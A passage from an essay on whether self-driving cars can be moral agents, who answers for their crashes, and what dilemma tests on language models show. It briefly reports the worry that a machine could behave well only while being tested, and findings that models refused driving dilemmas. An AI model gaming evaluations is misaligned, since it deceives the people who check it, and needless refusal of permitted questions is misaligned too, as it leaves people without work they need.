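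The fourth premise is especially doubtful. Investigators decide whether a driver was responsible for a crash by asking what she knew and did beforehand, not whether blaming her would improve traffic. If fining robotaxis led to safer software, that would be a good reason to fine them, but it would not be evidence that they deserved it.

Bernáth's objections from blame and from moral reasons apply to Semler's view, but his criticism of the Extension Argument does not, because she does not argue from the consequences of holding machines responsible. She can answer the objection from blame by separating responsibility from the ways people express blame, but her answer to the objection from moral reasons depends on her partly speculative claim about understanding.

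### Why today's cars do not qualify

Semler argues that a moral agent without consciousness is possible, but she denies that existing AI systems are moral agents. In her thesis, she argues that language models and systems that learn from rewards have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and that they have very little of the moral competence an agent needs.

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that when a self-driving car avoids people, this is not evidence that it intends to do what is right, because it is following rules its makers programmed. Lu proposes that a machine would have an ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu does not include feelings among these conditions, and leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires consciousness.

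Learning from rewards does not meet Lu's conditions either. Lu describes a military drone that gets better at sparing medics in simulated combat. The drone has learned to earn more points, but it has not revised any moral view. The same is true of a car that learns to avoid pedestrians in a simulator.

Formosa and colleagues think present AI systems do not qualify even as basic agents, and they use bacteria to explain why. A bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, swimming towards food and away from harmful substances. It is not conscious, but it acts for a goal of its own. An AI system, by contrast, pursues objectives that people have given it, within limits fixed by its training. A self-driving car therefore has only "basic machine autonomy". Unlike a remote-controlled car, it can follow a complicated algorithm without a person steering it, but it cannot choose its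 own goals or question its own values. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed values that others imposed on them.

The contrast with bacteria is not entirely convincing. The bacterium's goal came from evolution, much as the car's objectives came from engineers, so the difference cannot lie only in where the goals come from. Formosa and colleagues can reply, as supporters of the Organic view would, that the bacterium, unlike the car, maintains itself. Their claim that AI systems cannot adapt to new circumstances is also less accurate than it was, since some AI agents now change their plans during long tasks. But a car that could change its plans still could not assess whether its crash policy was fair.

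Formosa and colleagues do not rule out a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. They suggest that engineers might achieve it by combining moral principles with learning from examples, but are unsure whether the result would be real moral deliberation or a convincing imitation. To qualify, a machine would have to handle a wide variety of new situations. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has concluded that it ought to warn people. Even this toaster would probably not count as a moral agent, because it can only make toast and operate a light. A car that reasoned well about crashes but nothing else might fail for the same reason.

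### When a moral agent is the wrong one to decide

Suppose engineers one day build a car that has all four of Semler's capacities but feels nothing. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues that people need not be equally happy to let the car or a human make a moral decision. She does not think the car would reason worse than a person, but it would have no feelings and would not be a moral patient, and these differences sometimes matter.

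She assumes that only conscious beings can be moral patients, which some philosophers deny. On this assumption, nobody could wrong the car, even though it could wrong people. Floridi and Sanders call the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient "utterly unrealistic", but Formosa and colleagues think that artificial agents might be agents of this kind.

If nobody can wrong the car, it has no right to protect itself. Semler argues that an artificial agent would have to sacrifice itself to save a human from even a minor violation of her rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. Most people would allow a human driver to brake in her lane instead of risking her life by steering into a wall. An empty car that was a moral agent would have to hit the wall to spare a pedestrian, and only its owner could complain about the damage. If it had a passenger, the car would be sacrificing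 her too, and its own lack of interests does not settle whether it may do that.

Thomson later argued that a bystander who may refuse to turn the trolley onto himself can hardly turn it onto a stranger. Her argument doesn't apply in that form to an agent that nobody can wrong, because such an agent would have no right to refuse. But the stranger on the side track could still refuse, and it is hard to see why he should have less protection because the agent at the switch has nothing to lose.

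To show where feelings matter, Semler compares a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic must decide whether to move a customer up the queue because her cat is ill. Semler thinks an unfeeling mechanic would be fine, provided it weighed everyone's claims properly. The commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that might kill her. Semler would want a human as commander, because a military unit depends on mutual trust and shared feeling, and because the commander ought to feel the weight of the decision and live with its consequences. She would not allow artificial jurors either, partly because a juror should be someone who could be on trial herself, and an artificial juror never could be.

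Crash choices have something in common with all of these cases. The girl in the road is a stranger to the car, as the customer is to the mechanic, and does not need a relationship with it. But her life is at stake, as the soldier's is, and if she died her parents would want someone to feel the weight of her death. The comparison with jurors is also relevant, because people who write a crash policy cross roads and ride bicycles too and may one day be among its victims, whereas the car has no life to lose.

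These considerations matter little in the last second before a crash, because Semler's comparison assumes that the human and the machine are equally competent, and a self-driving car may brake sooner than a person. They matter more when somebody decides, months earlier, how much risk cyclists should bear for the sake of passengers, a decision people have time to make themselves. Even if a company's AI system were a moral agent, Semler's argument would be a reason not to let it write the crash policy.

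Semler thinks people should generally not hand difficult, high-stakes moral decisions to AI systems, partly because making such decisions helps shape them as moral agents. But she accepts the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that it may sometimes be better to delegate a tragic choice, in which every option leaves some moral stain. A crash dilemma could be such a choice. However, the benefit Semler has in mind goes to the person who avoids the decision, and a victim's family might not think that sparing the engineers a painful choice justified leaving it to a machine.

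## The view that the designers decide and the car does not

Several philosophers see self-driving cars much as they would a speed bump, which slows traffic because a council decided to slow it and makes no decision itself. When a car leaves a cyclist 1.3 metres of space instead of 1.5, it carries out an ethical choice made by the people who set the gap.

People on either side of the argument about consciousness can hold this view. Véliz thinks a moral agent must be able to feel and Semler disagrees, but both deny that today's machines are moral agents. The view is harder to apply to cars that learn, because they may do things that nobody chose.

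### Johnson on computers as moral entities

The philosopher Deborah Johnson thought that the debate about computers had become stuck between two mistakes. Some people called computers moral agents, while others treated them as neutral tools outside morality. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that a computer is a "moral entity" without being a moral agent. She starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly set for an action:

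1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent's body does something.
3. The mental states cause what the body does.
4. This has an effect on the world.
5. The effect harms or helps a moral patient.

A self-driving car that brakes for a child seems to meet every condition except the one about mental states. Even if engineers could describe the car's internal states as beliefs and desires, Johnson thinks the car would lack a freely formed intention. In her example, John and Jack have the same desires and the same beliefs about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. Only John shoots, because only he freely formed the intention to shoot.

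Neural networks can be unpredictable, which some people take as a sign of freedom. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a reason to leave the question open, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism would also reject her test, since they don't think freedom requires unpredictability.

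Her own account of what computers are doesn't depend on this argument. Suppose a soldier buries a landmine, and years after the war a child steps on it and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldier meant to kill this child. But people built the mine to explode under pressure and put it in that field, which makes it different from a falling rock. To explain the death, we have to consider the designer, the device and the user together.

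A robotaxi fits this account if the user is the company that puts it on the road rather than the passenger, who chooses little more than a destination. Johnson's account also allows people to criticise the car itself. A car that squeezes past cyclists is a bad thing to have on the road, even though nobody can sensibly blame it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek similarly thinks that technology helps shape how people perceive and act.

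Johnson thinks a program's ability to learn does not change who is responsible for it. She imagines a program that breaks into computers and gets better at it with practice, until its designer no longer knows exactly how it works. She writes that "it learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, the designer and the user should answer for the risk they took in releasing something they did not fully understand.

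Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, allows that a machine may choose its actions but argues that it has an excuse, because its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind its choices. Parents and teachers also shape a child's beliefs and desires, but that does not excuse her for the rest of her life. The difference may be that she can later question what they taught her, whereas a present-day car can't question its crash policy.

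### Whether cars need ethics of their own

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argue that engineers don't need to teach cars ethics, and doubt that they could. Engineers would have to choose which moral theory to program into a car, and every theory sometimes leads to answers that many people reject. A car that learns from human drivers will learn what they commonly do, including speeding and tailgating.

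The Etzionis mainly argue that most of a driver's ethical decisions are not up to the driver. Legislatures already require people to stop at red lights and stay at the scene of a crash, and a self-driving car only has to obey. For choices that the law leaves open, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers the owner's values from her behaviour. If she buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental group, the bot might have her car switch off its engine at stops. Another bot could monitor a car that learns, and reset it if it learned to speed from the traffic around it.

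One objection is that a bot would copy an owner's harmful values. The Etzionis reply that society leaves a choice to individuals only after judging that it does no serious harm. This is too optimistic about driving. The law may set a minimum gap for overtaking cyclists, but it doesn't settle how much more room a car should leave. That extra room affects the cyclist's safety, so it shouldn't depend on the owner's tastes. Robotaxis also have no owner on board for a bot to study.

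In the rare crashes that neither the law nor the owner's values cover, the Etzionis would have the car choose at random whom to harm and let no-fault insurance pay. But choosing at random is also a policy that somebody has to decide on. If a car must kill either five people or one, that person has to decide that an average of three deaths is better than one.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that companies should not sell artificial moral agents, meaning machines that do their own moral reasoning, until someone gives a good reason for building them. A common reason offered is that robots will inevitably face moral situations. They reply that a robot can be in such a situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The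 AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator still makes the decisions.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the argument that robots should have moral reasoning to stop them from hurting people. They point out that manufacturers already make dangerous machines safer in simpler ways, such as putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors. If a machine is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where people use it. Nobody knew which move AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, would make next, but it endangered nobody because it could only play Go.

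Robotaxi companies restrict their cars to certain areas, but a city street is still much less predictable than a Go board. A guard on a lawnmower's blade protects everyone, whereas making a car safer for cyclists may make it less safe for its occupants. A robotaxi also has nobody like Corti's operator to make the decision just before a crash. A defender of van Wynsberghe and Robbins can reply that people already made that decision when they wrote the crash policy.

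### Why the question may be political

If people decide in advance, it matters which people decide. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that the political community should make the decision, and that the decision is not mainly a moral one.

On their account, a person asks a moral question when she asks what she should do about other people's interests, treating those interests as important in themselves. A political question is one a community asks about what "we" should do, given our ends and means. A human driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question, or a selfish one if she thinks only of herself. A car can't ask itself anything, and the legislator who regulates its software has to work out, without being in an emergency, which rule would best serve the community's ends.

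Himmelreich also treats crash policy as political, but Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think he does not go far enough, because he still describes his work as ethics and wants policy to reflect people's individual values. In their view, legislators should consider those values as facts, along with accident statistics, when deciding how to achieve the community's broader ends. They therefore think citizens who had met experts and discussed the public good would be a better source than the Moral Machine.

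They also answer Goodall's argument that cars need moral algorithms because the law can't cover every emergency. Lin gives the example of a small branch in the road. A car that always obeyed the law might stop dead instead of briefly crossing a double yellow line, and the car behind might hit it. But the law often has a defence of necessity, which lets someone break a rule to prevent a greater harm. A judge can apply it to a new case without choosing a moral theory.

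They want every car in a territory to follow the same rules, and they oppose letting buyers choose how altruistic their car's software is. They think a legislature could reasonably give pedestrians priority in most circumstances, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and everyone is sometimes a pedestrian and sometimes a passenger.

Their account has a weakness, though. A community might adopt a policy that puts quick journeys for the majority above the safety of a minority who cycle. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that people may criticise such a policy morally, but on their account it could still be good politics if it served the community's ends. A cyclist who objected would want the legislature to treat her moral complaint as a reason to change the policy, even if most citizens disagreed with her.

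### The responsibility gap

The designer-decides view is simplest when engineers write each rule by hand. Suppose instead that a company trains a neural network on millions of hours of driving and tests the car thoroughly, but the network has learned to treat a person sitting in the road under a blanket as rubbish that the car can drive over. Nobody wrote this rule or knew about it until the car killed someone.

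Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can fairly take the blame in cases like this. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.

Matthias thinks society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he does not consider this realistic. Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmer for a choice the weapon made itself, or the commanding officer for an attack he did not control, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Since Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for deaths in war, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

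Johnson would say that the company took a risk when it released the car. This answers part of the argument, because a company with a large fleet can estimate how often its cars will hurt someone, even though it can't predict a particular crash. If it skipped tests or ignored warnings, people can blame it for that.

The difficult case is a company that did everything anyone could reasonably ask. It may deserve no blame for the death, just as a careful driver may deserve none when a tyre bursts from an undetectable flaw. People accept that some deaths are nobody's fault, but they may not accept a technology that makes many deaths nobody's fault, especially if the company profits from each journey. The more a company relies on software it can't inspect, the more easily it can say that it could not have known.

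### Who should pay, and who is in charge

In 2015 the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. They worried that making manufacturers fully liable might discourage them from developing cars that would save lives. They also doubted that a user could fairly be expected to watch the road and step in, since people are bad at paying attention when they have nothing to do. They argued that everyone who uses a self-driving car exposes other people to some risk, and that the person whose car happens to crash is unlucky and has done nothing worse than the other users.

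Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people use self-driving cars, and that these cars cause 50 serious crashes a year costing £2 million each. Split equally, the cost to each user would be £100 a year, and no victim would have to prove that anyone was at fault. This is a good way to compensate victims, but it gives the company less reason to prevent crashes unless the insurer can charge it more when its cars perform badly. A victim's family may also want someone to admit to a mistake, which compensation alone does not provide.

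Nyholm defends a different reply in a 2018 paper on human-robot collaboration. He accepts that a self-driving car is an agent in a narrow domain, because it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows rules. But it acts under the authority of people who can stop it or change how it works, so he compares them to supervisors. The person behind the wheel supervises a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, while the company's staff are more likely to supervise a car that needs no driver, by monitoring its performance and updating its software.

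Nyholm and Johnson disagree about whether the car acts, but both look for responsibility among the people around it. Nyholm's account usefully focuses on who can change the car's behaviour. After the death of the person under the blanket, the company can retrain the network and the passenger can't. If the company leaves the fault in place, it is plainly to blame for the next death. The account is less helpful about the first death, when the supervisors didn't yet know anything was wrong.

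### The operator in Tempe

Supervision can also put the blame on someone who had little real control. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to do so, because she was looking at her phone.

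The investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators badly and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. To avoid reacting to false alarms, its software delayed hard braking for a second after detecting an emergency, and the company relied on the operator to respond in that time.

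In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A human operator can absorb the blame for a system that other people designed, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Vasquez was still partly to blame, because she had agreed to watch the road and could have braked. But Uber's managers had chosen a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and they could have changed it before anyone died.

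### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people have "meaningful human control" over a system only if it meets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as their interest in safety. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. A car can meet both conditions without a human driver, and having one does not guarantee that it meets either.

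Engineers at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn the tracking condition into software. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulate a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means crossing into the lane for oncoming traffic. The software continuously gives three people a score from 0 to 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons:

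- The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane.
- The cyclist wants the car to keep its distance. Her score falls if it comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver wants to get on. Her score falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the software triggers a search for a new path, and the planner may then give a traffic rule less weight than usual. Without this check, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the check was used, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

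The scores contain ethical choices of their own. The policymaker's score is

score = *e*^(−0.2 × *d*)

where *d* is how far the car is over the centre line, in metres. It doesn't fall below 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres into the other lane, so an engineer who picked 0.2 also decided how far the car may break the rule before the software objects on the policymaker's behalf. The driver's score is a poor measure of delay. If the car dropped back to 13 metres and crawled along behind the cyclist indefinitely, all three scores would stay at 1. This is the problem with proxies that Véliz describes, in a very simple form.

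Suryana and colleagues say their check detects a conflict between people's reasons but does not resolve it. Their other 2025 paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues), compares four paths the vehicle could choose: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. Each path's total is a weighted sum of the policymaker's, driver's and cyclist's scores.

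When the weights were equal, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the widest gap, while giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Suryana and colleagues added a penalty for unequal weights so that the software could not ignore anyone. But the penalty depends only on the weights, so it reduces all four paths' totals by the same proportion and can't change which scores highest. If someone's weight is zero, every path scores zero.

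They present the method as a way to make priorities visible. They do not say which weights are right, so someone still has to decide how much a cyclist's safety should count. If a company's cars kept taking the smallest gap, a regulator could use the method to work out which weights would explain it and ask the company to justify them. The method would also help with tracing, because a named person would have to take responsibility for the weights.

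### Choosing a practice of responsibility

The philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued in 2020 that the debate about artificial moral agents had become unproductive. One side thinks moral agency requires consciousness or free will and the other disagrees, but much of the dispute is about how to use the term "moral agent". Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead whether and how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming, punishing, trusting and delegating decisions.

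This makes the question about cars more practical, because a city can compare ways of responding to a robotaxi that drives through a red light without first settling what a moral agent is. It could suspend the car, fine the company, require a software update or make an engineer explain the error at a public hearing. Suspending the car would achieve little if a thousand others had the same software. A fine or an update might prevent the next offence, and a hearing would give people an explanation.

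The proposal leaves the older question open. As Bernáth objects, good consequences do not show that anyone deserves blame. Suffering also still matters, because punishing a machine that can suffer might be cruel. Behdadi and Munthe's approach works best for today's cars because almost nobody thinks they can suffer, so the useful practices all concern people and companies.

### Who answers for the car in law

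Legislators in Germany, Britain and California have likewise given duties to people and companies, without having to decide whether a car is a moral agent.

Germany's 2021 law, which also restricts how a car may weigh lives in a crash, requires every self-driving vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The law is stricter than the Delft software, which lets the car cross the line without a supervisor's approval.

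The supervisor doesn't have to watch each car constantly and could not step in during the last second before a crash, so the people who wrote and approved the crash policy still decide what the car does. The vehicle's registered keeper must compensate victims even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor.

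Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how each authorised car drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but she must take over if it gives her proper warning. A car with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Regulators can fine the companies or withdraw their permission, and it is a crime for them to hide safety information or give false information. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

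The Act would have treated a case like Vasquez's differently only if the car had been authorised to drive itself. Vasquez was supposed to monitor a test car, and a safety driver in a British trial still has a driver's duties. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or at making the roads safer overall. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full system in the second half of 2027, and brought forward permits for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

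In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike a traffic ticket, the notice does not carry an automatic fine. It may still matter more, because an illegal U-turn by one car may show how every car with the same software would behave, and the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

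## What passing a dilemma test shows about a machine

Lawmakers can leave open whether a car is a moral agent, but researchers who want an answer need a way to test a machine. A common proposal is to give it moral problems and judge its answers. Since 2023, researchers have given language models, the software behind chatbots, thousands of crash scenarios like the trolley problem, partly because engineers have begun building these models into driving systems.

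A machine might pass a dilemma test by making the same choices as people, by sounding like a person, or by giving good reasons. Whether a machine that did all three would be a moral agent is a separate question.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested testing machine intelligence through conversation. An interrogator types questions to a person and a machine, and the machine passes if she can't reliably tell them apart. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000. They hoped to bypass disagreements about ethical standards, since a Kantian and a utilitarian might agree that a machine had passed even if they disagreed about how it should behave.

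In the simplest version, the interrogator discusses morality with a person and a machine. In another, she reads descriptions of what each did, without any details that would identify them. Allen and colleagues saw that a machine could fail this second version by behaving better than the person. For example, she might compare two records of driving past a school. One driver slowed to 25 km/h and braked half a second after a child appeared, while the other was doing 45 km/h and braked late. She could easily tell that the first was the machine, so it would fail. The researchers therefore suggested a comparative test, in which she judges whether either behaved less morally. The machine passes if she does not judge its behavior to be worse than the person's.

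*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. In the test, 299 American adults rated written moral evaluations without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness, so it passed the comparative test. But when the researchers asked which evaluations came from a computer, the participants did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original test. The participants may have recognized its evaluations because they seemed better than the human ones.

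This shows that people admired what GPT-4 wrote, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 would act. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test examines conversation, while morality is mainly about action. For example, a person can explain well why drivers should stop at crossings and still fail to stop at them.

In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation was the wrong basis for a moral test, even one that looks at actions. They had three main worries:

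- **Deception.** A machine could behave well only while someone was testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar with emissions, because their software recognised laboratory tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.
- **Inadequate reasoning.** A car might spare a pedestrian because its software mistook her for a concrete post that would damage the bumper.
- **Inferior performance.** A machine built to resemble people may do worse than it could. A self-driving car that can react in half a second should not wait a second longer to seem human.

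Arnold and Scheutz instead recommend verification, in which designers make a system's reasoning transparent enough for others to check it and predict what the system will do. For example, an inspector could examine the weight a car's planner gives to a pedestrian's injury and check that the planner never exceeds its risk limit when a safer path is available. This is much easier with an explicit cost function than with a single trained network, but inspection can't show that the weight is right.

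The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. One argument for judging machines by their behaviour is that people judge each other this way. As Lu points out, people don't need direct access to someone's experiences to treat her as a moral agent. They look at how she behaves, whether she responds to reasons, and whether she can justify herself and change her mind. But they also know that she has a human brain and grew up among other people, so they need less evidence from her behaviour than they would from a machine's.

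### LaCroix on dilemmas as benchmarks

Computer scientists often measure progress with a benchmark, which is a set of test items and a way of scoring a system's answers. A program that correctly labels 90% of a set of photographs is better at the task than one that correctly labels 85%. This comparison works because each photograph has a correct label.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that moral dilemmas can't test a machine's ethics because they have no right answer by design. Philosophers use them to compare cases, changing one detail to see whether people's reactions change and then looking for an explanation. The result is a conditional claim that if people react in a certain way, a certain principle explains why. An engineer can't conclude from this that throwing the switch is correct.

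Researchers who use the Moral Machine as a benchmark use the average survey response in place of a correct answer. LaCroix says the score then measures how closely a machine agrees with the people who took the survey, and that researchers often present this as a measure of how ethical the machine is. He worries about companies adopting such a standard. A manufacturer could advertise its car as ethical because it did well on trolley cases, and buyers would not know that the score only measured agreement with a survey.

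Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts may reply that public agreement is the closest thing to a correct answer. LaCroix accepts that the survey would then be the right tool, but says researchers should still be clear that they are measuring opinions.

LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer is stronger than his argument needs. Foot thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, so on her view the case does have a right answer. But a benchmark needs answers that its users can agree on before they grade anything, and philosophers have not agreed on the trolley problem. LaCroix allows that if people had established that utilitarianism was correct, they could use dilemmas to check whether a machine followed it.

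His argument also allows for easier tests. If a car could either stop safely or run over a child, everyone would agree that it should stop, and a machine that chose otherwise would be unfit to drive. Harder cases can show whether a machine is consistent, even when nobody knows the right answer. A machine has a fault if it spares the child in one crash and the old man in an identical crash with the options presented in reverse order.

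### Moral Machine dilemmas for language models

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, generated 50,000 dilemmas using the original website's method and described each one in words. Takemoto labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", asked the model which was better for autonomous driving, and then calculated the same nine effect sizes that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people.

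| Model | Dilemmas it clearly answered | Strongest tendencies in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 95% of 50,000 | Saving more people, humans over pets, women over men |
| GPT-4 | About 95% of 10,000 | Humans over pets, saving more people, people who obey the law |
| PaLM 2 | Nearly all of 50,000 | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men |
| Llama 2 (smallest version) | About 80% of 50,000 | Saving more people, high status over low, passengers over pedestrians |

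GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human results. Google's PaLM 2 was furthest away and slightly favored saving the smaller group. When the models had the same preferences as people, those preferences were often stronger. For example, GPT-4 saved humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones more consistently than the website's visitors did.

A larger version of Llama 2 answered almost none of the questions, so Takemoto left it out. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also reports that models often refused these dilemmas because of their safety mechanisms. Refusing may be sensible for a chatbot, but a car that can't stop in time will hit something even if its software gives no answer.

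Newer studies cover many more models. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 and found signs that larger models answered more like people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations, from 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a trillion. He treated each model's nine effect sizes as a point in a space with nine dimensions, and measured its distance from the human point:

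*D* = √((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²)

Here *m* is the model's effect size for an attribute and *h* is the human one. The distance shrank with the model's size *S* roughly as *S*^−0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models, while release date made no clear difference once Takemoto accounted for size.

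In 2024 Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. They compared the answers in each language with Moral Machine data from the places where people speak it, and the match varied considerably between languages. A car's choice between two pedestrians should presumably not depend on the language its engineers used for the prompt. But people's answers can also depend on language. In several experiments, people were more willing to push the heavy man off the footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language.

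### How wording changes the answers

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's 2023 experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then made small changes that should not have mattered. Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the model's decisions and reversed some of its apparent preferences. Swapping the two labels also made a notable difference.

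They also found that the dilemmas were flawed because some attributes appeared more often under one label than the other. Suppose, for example, that a model picks Case 1 60% of the time regardless of its content, and Case 1 spares the younger group in 80% of the dilemmas. The model will then spare the young in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the dilemmas and the old in 44%. It will seem to prefer the young by 12 percentage points, although age had no influence on its answers.

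After Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, they found that some models chose at random on several attributes. Every model they tested changed some of its preferences after minor rewording. The researchers conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". But the same models did well on cases with no conflict between values, whatever the wording. According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, the researchers want others to check that a model's answers are reliable before interpreting them.

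A model's answer to a dilemma can also depend on how the question is worded. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a car should swerve and when asked whether it should stay in its lane, and an engineer could not turn those two answers into a crash policy.

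Takemoto's 2026 study included far newer and larger models, but it gave them all the same prompt, so it can't show whether they would keep their answers if someone relabelled the options. Part of the improvement with size may also have little to do with morality. A small model that confuses who is in the car will answer partly at random, which pushes its effect sizes towards zero. A larger model's answers could be closer to people's just because it reads the dilemma correctly.

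### What matching people's answers shows

A model could score poorly for a good reason, even if its answers never changed with the wording. The human effect size for age is 0.49. Ignoring age would alone put a model 0.49 away from people, while sparing the young every time would give it an effect size of 1 and put it 0.51 away. The two models would get nearly the same score, although the first complies with the German rule against weighing people by age and the second breaks it every time. Takemoto says that the human results are not a universal moral standard and that they come mostly from Western countries.

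A machine could also match a population's overall choices without reasoning like anyone in it. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the young about three times out of four. Perhaps three-quarters of them always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. A model could match that total by sparing the child in three crashes and the old man in the fourth, with no reason for treating the fourth differently.

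A close match suggests that the model has learned a good deal about which features people treat as morally important, and on Semler's account, knowing this is part of having moral concepts. A regulator might use such a model to predict which policies the public would dislike, but a machine can predict moral opinions without holding any itself.

Lu distinguishes moral conformity, or acting in line with moral norms, from having a morality of one's own. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of moves and evaluating them with human-designed rules, and few people credited it with insight. AlphaGo later found Go strategies that professional players studied and adopted, and many people did credit it with understanding the game. Lu thinks a machine might similarly earn credit for a morality of its own if it developed principles its makers had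 not supplied, applied them to new cases, and taught people something. Agreeing with a 2018 survey would not be evidence of such originality. The analogy with Go is imperfect because everyone agrees on who won a game, while people would have to decide whether a surprising new moral principle from a machine was an insight or a mistake.

### Whether a stated reason is the real one

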